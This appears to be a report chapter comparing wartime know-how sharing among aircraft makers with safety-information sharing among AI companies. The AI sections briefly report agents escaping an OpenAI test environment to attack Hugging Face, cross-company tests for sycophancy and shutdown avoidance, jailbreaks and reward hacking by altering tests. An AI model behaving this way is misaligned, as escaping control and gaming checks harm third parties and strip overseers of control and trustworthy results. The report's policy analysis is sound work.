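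Bessen and Nuvolari (2019) argued in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* that a new method need not lower the price for some time. The plants using it often can't supply the whole market, so the price stays high enough to keep older plants with higher costs in business. A company with the new method earns the difference between that price and its own lower costs. It can tell another such company about an improvement without losing that profit, because neither can expand enough to drive out the old plants. In the nineteenth-century cases they studied, one common limit on expansion was a shortage of people who knew how to build and run the new equipment.

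In 1942 the services wanted more aircraft than the industry could build, so a better method at Vultee took no orders away from Lockheed. By the spring of 1944 factories were building more than the forces could use, and one company's better method was more likely to take orders from its rivals.

*Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) draws its main evidence from American steel minimills, plants that melt scrap instead of making steel from ore. Von Hippel and his interviewers spoke to managers at eleven firms: the four largest, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which other managers had named as an exception. All except Quanex said they routinely traded process know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some said they had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up its equipment. Von Hippel couldn't check these reports, but the managers independently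 gave very similar accounts.

In a typical trade, an engineer with a problem phones someone he knows at another firm. The other engineer helps if the answer isn't vital to his own firm and the caller seems likely to be useful later. Nobody keeps accounts, but the caller feels obliged to return the favour. Unlike collective invention, in which firms tell everyone, this trading leaves out firms with nothing to offer. Von Hippel suspected that the Cleveland ironmakers had really been trading too, and had published only what no longer gave them an advantage.

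He explained the trading with a simple model. Let R be the profit that a firm makes from a piece of know-how when its rival has it too, and let ΔR be the extra profit it makes when the rival doesn't. Suppose that two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks, and that the two pieces are equally valuable. The first firm's profit depends on what both of them do:

| | The rival shares | The rival keeps its secret |
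|---|---|---|
| **The firm shares** | 2R | R |
| **The firm keeps its secret** | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how. A firm earns R from each piece it has, plus ΔR if its rival lacks that piece. In any one deal, a firm does best by taking the rival's know-how and giving nothing back. But if both firms withhold their know-how, each earns R + ΔR, whereas each would earn 2R if both shared. Sharing is therefore better for both over many deals if R is larger than ΔR.

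Von Hippel thought that most know-how meets this condition because a competent engineer could work it out independently, given time and money, so a firm gains only a small advantage by keeping it secret. In his example, an aerospace engineer was having trouble making a part accurately from a new composite material. A colleague at a rival firm told him which mould design and temperatures had worked there. Without the advice, the engineer's firm could have put up with a high scrap rate until he solved the problem himself.

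Aerospace engineers also told von Hippel and his students that they stopped sharing when a competition for an important government contract approached, and started again after the award. Just before a bid, a rival has no time to work out the answer itself, so ΔR rises. Von Hippel called his evidence from outside steel anecdotal. Still, the aerospace accounts come from much the same industry about forty years after the councils, so some sharing between aircraft companies evidently needed neither a world war nor a formal council, though it did need a pause in the competition for orders.

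### A jig that saves 1,500 hours

The example below shows how much the form of contract could matter. Its figures are invented, although 15,000 hours is close to what Lockheed needed for a P-38 in January 1943.

Company A and Company B each need 15,000 hours of labour to build an aircraft. A designs a jig that saves 1,500 hours. If labour costs $1 an hour, that saves $1,500 per aircraft, ignoring the small cost of making the jig. B could use the same jig. Without it, either company would have to charge $60,000 per aircraft to cover its costs and earn an ordinary profit.

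Suppose first that the two companies bid against each other for an order of 1,000 aircraft. If A keeps the jig secret, B can't bid below $60,000. A can bid slightly less, win the order and make almost $1,500 extra on each aircraft, or about $1.5 million in all. If A reveals the jig, both companies can bid $58,500, and competition pushes the price down to that. A then has an even chance of winning and makes no extra profit if it does. In von Hippel's terms, R is zero and ΔR is $1.5 million, so A should keep its secret.

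Now suppose the government gives each company its own order for 1,000 aircraft under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The aircraft are different, but the jig works for both. Each aircraft is expected to cost $60,000, and the fee is 6 per cent of that, or $3,600, so each company will earn $3.6 million. If A uses the jig, the government repays $1.5 million less in costs, and A's fee doesn't change. The same happens with B if A shows it the jig.

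| | Competitive bidding | Cost-plus-fixed-fee contract |
|---|---|---|
| A's extra profit if it keeps the jig secret | $1.5 million | None |
| A's extra profit if it reveals the jig | None | None |
| B's extra profit from receiving the jig | None, but B has an even chance of the order | None |
| Hours that B saves on 1,000 aircraft | 1.5 million, if it wins the order | 1.5 million |

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, A loses nothing by sharing, but B can make little profit from what it receives. A has no financial reason to hide the jig or to send an engineer to explain it, and B has little financial reason to ask, so their decisions depend on other motives.

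B still saves 1.5 million hours, about a year's work for 600 people on a 48-hour week. Or it could use the same workforce to build 1,111 aircraft in the time it would have taken to build 1,000. If the government ordered the extra 111 at the same fee, B would earn about $400,000 more. A company could therefore still profit from a rival's know-how by building more aircraft.

Some of the companies' wartime contracts had fixed prices. B would keep the saving on these at first, but the government could lower the price of the next order, and taxes and renegotiation could take much of the rest. According to the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America, the price of a B-17 fell from about $240,000 in 1942 to $125,000 in 1944, and that of a C-54 transport from $390,000 to $208,000. The Chamber may have chosen aircraft whose prices had fallen a lot, but the examples show that the government received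 a good part of the savings.

Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts carried some risk too, because auditors could refuse to reimburse a cost the company had already paid. The companies had little in reserve to cover such losses. At the end of 1942, eleven large makers had on average only $1.09 in cash, inventories and other current assets for each dollar they owed in the short term.

### Schedules, workers and reputation

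The most obvious reason the companies wanted one another's know-how was that they were struggling to deliver aircraft. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943, according to *The Production Record*. A study quoted in the chapter found that the time needed to build management teams was one of the main limits on this expansion. A manager who had run a plant of 3,500 people had probably never dealt with the parts shortages and crowded floors of a much larger plant, but his counterpart at another company might have solved the same problem a month earlier.

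This motive also fits what the council worked on. Much of its attention went to training, housing, transport and the draft, which affected every company's ability to deliver aircraft but gave none of them a better design.

Patriotism surely mattered too, though it is hard to measure. Eastern executives presumably cared as much about winning as the Californians did, but they founded their council seven months later. Patriotism may have made executives willing to share, but they still had to work out how to organise it, and they still complained about profits.

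The industry worried about its reputation too. In mid-1944 *Chamber Gives Postwar Blueprint to Congress*, a newsletter issue from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America, reported that 24 aircraft and parts makers had earned a net 1.8 per cent on their 1943 sales, compared with 3.2 per cent for car makers. It objected to analysts who compared profits with invested capital instead, because that made the earnings look high. But the analysts had a point, since the government owned many of the factories and a small margin on very large sales could therefore be a good return on the owners' money. Executives who feared that the public would remember them as profiteers had reason to build a record of helping their rivals. This evidence dates from 1944, though, and doesn't show that reputation was on their minds when they founded the council.

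The engineers had their own reasons to share. Von Hippel pointed out that engineers who help people at other firms may find it easier to get jobs there later, as long as they don't betray their employer's vital secrets, since firms don't want to hire someone who has done that. The East Coast council's effort to stop members from hiring away one another's workers would have weakened this motive.

### Separate orders

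The important condition for sharing was that the companies weren't bidding against one another, which could be true even when they built the same aircraft. In the B-17 pool, Boeing, Douglas and Vega all built the same bomber and exchanged more about it than the council members exchanged about most things. The government had already divided the work among them, so Douglas could learn to build a B-17 faster without taking Boeing's order.

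The Army could shift its orders from one type of plane to another, and some rivals built planes for the same role. Lockheed's P-38 and Republic's P-47 were both fighters, and Curtiss's C-46 and Douglas's C-54 were both transports. A company that helped a rival build a competing type faster therefore took some risk of losing orders. The risk was small while the Army wanted all of these planes, but it grew with the cutbacks of 1944. Companies might then have become less willing to share, as the engineers von Hippel studied did before a bid. The gaps in the national council's committee reports from that year are consistent with such a change but don't prove it.

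### What the buyer could do

Sometimes companies shared because the buyer asked them to. Harry Defoe, a shipbuilder, testified that his company had drawn the plans for the Navy's 173-foot submarine chasers and, at the Navy's request, had given them to all the other builders free. The War Department had also asked for the B-17 pool.

But the aircraft makers didn't do everything officials wanted. The Army Air Forces expected each maker to run its own modification centre. The companies were already too busy, so the Army turned to the airlines. If the makers could decline that work, they could probably also have declined to spend much time on a council.

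The government, as the buyer, could also reward cooperation. Under the second Renegotiation Act, the officials who decided how much profit a company could keep had to consider its "cooperation with the Government and other contractors in supplying technical assistance" (quoted in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Practices and Procedures Under the Renegotiation Act of 1951*, 1970). A company that showed a rival how to make a jig could therefore hope to keep a little more of its profit. This accounts for some of the money missing from the illustration, though it went to the company that gave the help.

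The reward can't explain why the council began. The act became law on 25 February 1944, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, and even the first renegotiation law dates from April 1942, a month after the council was founded. The reward could have encouraged companies to keep sharing, or at least to advertise that they had. The Chamber's mid-1944 brief listed the councils' cooperation third among ten reasons for letting aircraft companies keep more profit, but it gave no example of a company that had received a larger profit for helping another.

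### Law and distance

Antitrust protection made sharing less risky for companies but didn't give them a reason to share. The California companies started before Congress granted immunity by statute, and the eastern companies waited about four months after it did. Protection may have mattered more for keeping the councils going, since company lawyers would have worried more as the meetings multiplied.

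The Californian plants were close together, which made it easier to borrow machines, but the eastern companies shared information without being near each other. The Californian companies had also been neighbours for years before they formed a council, so distance affected what companies could share more than whether they shared.

Regular meetings probably made the companies more willing to share. In von Hippel's model, a firm is tempted to take know-how without sharing its own, and the main protection is that its partners can refuse to share next time. Committee members met every month, so they could learn who answered questions properly. But they could punish a company for holding back only if they knew it had something to offer, and the council apparently had no way to check that the lists of reports were complete.

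The council was also more generous than the steel firms. Managers at the minimills insisted on getting something of similar value in return, but Ryan and Northrop belonged to the council on the same terms as Douglas, which was far larger and presumably had many more reports to offer. Douglas may have cared less about an equal exchange because it was giving up little profit. Sharing could also help Douglas directly by making the smaller firms better subcontractors.

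Some sharing benefits everyone without any bargain. Von Hippel gave as examples common technical standards, which can enlarge a market, and information about the dangers of dioxin, which chemical companies shared with rivals. The council's uniform test certificates for metal were of this sort.

### Know-how with a short life

Most of what the council described was process know-how, as von Hippel's model would predict. A competent factory manager could eventually find a better way to arrange a production line on his own, so a rival's help mainly saved him time. That time was very valuable in wartime, and the rival lost little by helping.

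But sharing process know-how can cost a company money. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because it could roll a shape that no other minimill could make. It lost that advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department. An aircraft maker selling at a fixed price in peacetime could have lost profits the same way by sharing a good jig.

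The expected end of the war could have both discouraged and encouraged sharing. When firms trade favours repeatedly, a known final date weakens the arrangement, because nobody can punish a company that cheats in the last round. The companies knew that the war would end but not when, which limited this problem until 1944. The expected end also made sharing safer, because much of what a company revealed would soon lose its value. In its 1944 brief the Chamber expected 14,000 transport aircraft to be available by the end of that year, including at least a five-year supply of C-54s. Airlines would have little reason to buy more of the same, so the makers would have to compete with new designs. The Chamber estimated that a large new airliner would cost about $15 million to develop.

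Companies expecting that kind of competition would share their methods for building wartime aircraft and protect their research for the next generation of aircraft. Douglas did roughly this when it let others use its aerodynamic data only for warplanes and only during the war. But the Chamber's newsletter claimed that the industry's production know-how would carry over into peacetime, so the companies didn't think it would become worthless.

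### Did they give only what was cheap?

A sceptic could say that the companies shared only what they could easily spare, and that their executives got credit for patriotism in return. Douglas lent a press that stood idle at night. North American sent wire from its stockroom. Boeing had already started its plastics research when it took on the work for everyone. The members exchanged 1,734 existing reports but wrote only seven master reports, which took up the time of scarce engineers. The one valuable research collection that a company offered came with restrictions, and no account names a company that used it.

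The published record largely supports the sceptic's view that the companies gave up little. It contains no case of a council member lending a machine it needed for its own production line, or voluntarily helping a rival build a competing aircraft at the expense of its own.

But a company can give a rival valuable help without giving up what it needs most. In the illustration, A loses nothing by showing B its jig, and B saves 1.5 million hours. Von Hippel compared know-how trading with lending spare parts to a rival that uses the same machine. If firms refuse to lend, each can eventually get its own parts, but all of them lose more time to breakdowns. What happened that night at the Douglas press was almost exactly this case.

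The sceptic also has to explain why the companies now had little to lose by sharing these things. In 1939 they had thought process know-how valuable enough to keep even from subcontractors, but by 1942 they were comparing tooling and plant layouts with direct rivals. Their methods were no less useful than before. Mishina's study of Boeing suggests that the hours per bomber fell because the work was better organised, so the companies were discussing the kind of know-how that mattered most to wartime output. They had less to lose because a rival who learned it could no longer use it to win their orders.

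Some wartime transfers did involve sacrifice. Boeing gave two competitors the means to build its best product, and Defoe gave away drawings that other yards might have had to pay for, both at the government's request.

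## Sharing safety know-how among AI companies

The aircraft makers lost little by helping one another while the government was giving each of them more orders than it could fill. AI companies compete for customers, but they have begun to exchange some safety know-how, meaning knowledge that makes AI systems safer or more secure. Most of the exchanges they have announced concern attacks on the systems and ways to misuse them. The announced exchanges do not cover capability know-how, which makes systems more capable, except where a capability is dangerous.

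| Arrangement | Who sees the inside information | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Rivals: six member companies | General summaries |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models (summer 2025) | Rivals: the two companies | Published results |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident (July 2026) | Three outside researchers | Published findings |
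| Embedded evaluators (from October 2026) | Evaluators that the company chooses | Published findings, sometimes with parts removed |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Each company's own auditor and board | Progress towards deadlines |

### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By May 2026, six companies were taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

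AI companies share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. One common weakness is vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so a warning can help the other company learn of the weakness before an attacker uses it.

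The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing one's own models, blocking known attacks and planning for incidents. Douglas similarly let other companies use its aerodynamic data only for warplanes.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It has since claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it described none of them and gave no figure for the exchanges. The aircraft council was also reporting on its own members, but it did give a figure for its reports. The agreement's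 full text isn't public, as a commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether a member must share anything or what happens if it misuses what it receives.

The most specific case of sharing to become public concerned distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect such copying through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post relaying a Bloomberg report. The same outsiders were harming all three companies,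 and a warning about fraudulent accounts doesn't help a rival build a better model.

The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies to the exchange and is exploring what it could share with governments. But it worries that companies will hold information back if telling one another about a problem means they must also report it to a regulator.

### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

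The testers used simulated situations to look for bad tendencies, such as flattering the user, trying to avoid being shut down, helping with misuse or undermining human oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, meaning prone to act against its makers' intentions. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests. Anthropic's models were more cautious, though they also flattered users.

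Each company learned how its models did on tests that its own staff hadn't designed. That is useful because a developer may overlook the same problem in both training and testing. OpenAI (2025) gave much the same reason for the exercise. Neither company had to explain how it trained its models, and everyone else could read the results.

The exercise covered only models already in public use, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The companies had relaxed some of their filters so that they could test each other's models more freely. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, though the dispute may have been unrelated to the tests.

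### Outsiders inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. They attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, called the incident the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

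OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the failure, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another safety group. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Still, they published their findings, so OpenAI's rivals and everyone else could learn from the failure.

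If companies conclude that admitting a problem invites a lawsuit, they may prefer to warn a few rivals privately, or nobody. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear how many of the 80 the state knew about from OpenAI's own disclosures.

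On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic started first, and by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal.

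OpenAI named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its terms were tighter. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise, and Mother Jones found many AI researchers who agreed.

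Under both schemes, rivals learn only what the evaluators publish. METR now works inside both companies, and it had already handled several companies' secrets for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved which non-public information it could use in the public version. The Pacific Aeronautical Library was also an intermediary between rivals, but it helped them find one another's reports, while METR has to keep each company's secrets from the others.

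### The accord and a possible standards body

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a meeting in December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each board should also have met by then to review compliance. The announced deadlines don't require the companies to share safety know-how with each other, or the auditors to give their findings to the government or the public.

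In Paris in November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, made a different promise, to allow some independent testing and give early warnings of danger. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promise.

The plan most like the aircraft council is for a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. It would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and support outside testing before a model's release, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of a report in The Information. The companies hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, as a US government centre already does.

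According to the same account, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. If so, officials encouraged this body more openly than anyone is known to have encouraged the Californian council. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Others feared that the body would make it harder for smaller companies and developers of open models to compete.

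### What rivals may legally exchange

Rivals can share a good deal of technical information without breaking the Sherman Act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, recommends that statement as a model for AI. The statement covers signs of an attack and defences against it, not prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans. A warning about a jailbreak fits that description well.

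An agreement to slow development is much riskier, because a court could see it as competitors restricting output. The aircraft councils faced less of this risk because their members were cooperating to build more. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI replied that the three companies planning the standards body didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

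Antitrust officials were sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any lab with a concern.

A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Antitrust Division and ask for a business review letter, in which the Division says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter gives less protection than a wartime certificate, because the Division can change its mind and private parties can still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint research venture against its harms.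 If the partners have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is closer to the wartime system. It provides for voluntary agreements between companies that would otherwise be competing, and the procedure is roughly this:

1. An authorised official finds that conditions may threaten national defence, and consults the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman before approaching the companies.
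2. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The government publishes notice of the meetings and keeps a full transcript.
3. The Attorney General has to find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement, or with none.
4. A company that acts within the agreement then has a defence if someone sues it under the antitrust laws.

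In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an official could probably make the same finding about AI-assisted cyberattacks. But the companies need a government sponsor to start the process, and in September President Trump was attacking efforts to slow AI down. They might have found a sponsor more easily for an agreement limited to security threats.

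Some members of Congress want a new exemption. In June 2026 Representative Latta of Ohio proposed to protect rivals that exchange information "in good faith exclusively for" an AI security purpose, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. In July Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would also cover agreements to delay or limit a release, as long as the companies first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing, according to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security, a question the wartime certificate had settled in advance.

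Senators also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Critics of the industry, such as Hanley and Rao in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), called the request for an exemption a ruse. The argument was still going on in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

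The officials are probably right that the law permits most exchanges about attacks. But according to Just Security, in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The steel engineers von Hippel studied, by contrast, could phone someone they knew. Clearer guidance would therefore help even if these exchanges are already legal, and it would not have to cover agreements to slow down. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity.

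### The wartime conditions today

The Army gave each aircraft maker its own orders, but AI companies compete for customers. A company that helps a rival make a safer product may lose business to it, particularly if buyers care about safety. However, a serious accident at one company can hurt every developer, so even a company with good safeguards has a reason to help a careless competitor. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down.

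AI companies have no single buyer that can set schedules and reward those that help. The White House can press them to make promises, as it did with the accord, but it has less control over them than the Army Air Forces had over Douglas. States can also sue, but lawsuits punish failures without rewarding anyone for warning a rival.

AI companies don't work mainly under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, so their profits do depend on keeping some secrets. Von Hippel compares R, the profit from know-how that a rival also has, with ΔR, the extra profit from having it alone. Suppose Google finds a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's model. If Google keeps quiet, it gains only if the attack embarrasses OpenAI and customers switch. If it warns OpenAI, it can hope for a warning in return. R is probably larger than ΔR here, so sharing is profitable over many exchanges. But for a new method of training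 a more capable model, ΔR could be billions of dollars.

AI companies have only partial protection from antitrust law when they share safety know-how, as the California aircraft makers did when they founded their council. The aircraft makers went ahead anyway, and so did the Forum's members, so incomplete protection seems to limit and slow sharing more than it prevents it.

Distance matters less than it did in 1942 because a company can send a jailbreak as a file, but regular contact still matters. The Forum brings together the teams that work on the same risks, and others may stop responding to a member that takes information without sharing its own.

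AI companies also have process know-how, such as methods for training and monitoring models safely. Unlike the aircraft council, though, they have mostly announced exchanges of reports on particular faults and attacks. Such reports are easier to share because a competent rival could often find the same fault eventually, and because a warning loses much of its value once everyone has fixed the problem.

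Finally, the aircraft makers expected their arrangement to end with the war. AI companies have no similar end point, which encourages them to trade favours because they can expect help in return later. But rivals could also use anything a company reveals against it for as long as the information stays useful. A company that expected to pull far ahead might also decide that it would soon not need its rivals' help.

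### Can safety know-how be separated from capability know-how?

The main objection to sharing safety know-how is that it can't be cleanly separated from capability know-how. A company that explains how it makes a model safe may also be explaining how to make a more capable one.

AI companies can share some safety knowledge without making a rival's model more capable. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak, a pattern of words that gets models to give dangerous instructions, it can send the pattern to Microsoft, whose engineers can test their own model, train it to refuse and add a filter. Microsoft doesn't learn how Anthropic built its model, and its own model doesn't get better at writing software or proving theorems. The fix might even make Microsoft's model slightly less useful, if it starts refusing harmless requests that resemble the attack.

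Know-how for preventing reward hacking is much harder to separate from know-how that makes a model more capable. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks and reward it when an automatic check registers success, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. Sometimes the model finds a way to satisfy the check without doing the task, for example by changing the test of whether its program works. Solving this problem makes the model more honest and also improves its training, because the model is then rewarded only for writing programs that work. A rival that learned how to design checks that prevent reward hacking would get a safer model, and probably one that is better at programming.

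Information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter to outside evaluators judging a model's risks, and this has led to disputes over what the evaluators may publish, according to a person familiar with past dealings who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic shares a great deal with METR, but not the architecture of its models. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that commercial sensitivity is one reason it does not publish information about computing power and training.

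The Forum tries to avoid the problem by restricting how members use what they receive. That works fairly well for a list of jailbreaks, which has few other uses, but less well for know-how like the reward check. One permitted use is "safe development of models", which can include making artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. An engineer who learns a good way to make such data will still know it when she works on an ordinary training run.

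The overlap also limits what a new exemption could do. Latta's proposal covers exchanges made "exclusively" for security, and the Senate bill would leave companies to prove that they had no other purpose. Sharing a jailbreak would easily qualify. But if a company gave a rival its method of preventing reward hacking, a plaintiff could argue that both also wanted to improve their products, so a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing it.

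So the objection is strong for some of the most valuable safety know-how and weak for warnings about attacks. AI companies roughly follow this division in what they share with each other. They can still show what they withhold to an evaluator that builds no competing models, and the evaluator can tell the public whether the company's checks work. But a rival with the same problem still has to find its own solution.

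## Pooling capability know-how among AI companies

The exchanges that AI companies have announced don't include methods for making models more capable, the closest thing they have to an aircraft maker's jigs and factory layouts. But OpenAI once promised to help a rival in certain circumstances, other people have proposed merging the leading companies' work, and several competing AI companies contribute to a US government programme.

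### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

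The commitment in OpenAI's charter goes further than anything the aircraft council did. Douglas shared its aerodynamic data while it went on building its own aircraft, whereas OpenAI would give up its own attempt and help a competitor finish. The closest wartime parallel is Douglas building Boeing's B-17, but Douglas had its own government orders for those bombers, and the charter doesn't mention any payment for OpenAI's help.

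The promise would also be hard to apply. OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival was, and the rival might be hiding its progress. Suppose OpenAI and Google each had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would have to concede that Google was ahead, even though their chances looked equal. It would also have to start helping just when secrets were most valuable. The aerospace engineers von Hippel studied, by contrast, stopped sharing when a big contract was about to be decided.

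OpenAI later wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the charter clause was about assisting other organisations "to advance safety", which could mean sharing only safety know-how. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for the company and does not repeat the promise. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on the company's website in June, but that month OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

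Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That sounds more like a joint pause than pooling know-how. He also seems to have become more worried about any one project winning. Earlier in April he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring", whereas under the charter OpenAI would have helped the leading project to build AGI.

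### One project for the West

In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style push for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence (Semafor, *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence*, 2025).

A month later, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, examined whether the West should merge its AGI projects. A merged project would combine the companies' computing power and staff as well as their methods, so it would pool far more than the aircraft council, whose members remained separate companies with their own products.

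Forethought also considered narrower arrangements. In one, a single project would do only the safety testing and the pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. It would have to give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt these and compete to sell them. In another, the companies would stay separate, and the government would make the leader sell its rivals the weights of its older models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The leader could keep its best model, but would have to sell any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best.

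A separate note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft of a treaty for a project run by several countries.

### The Genesis Mission

When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models for research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

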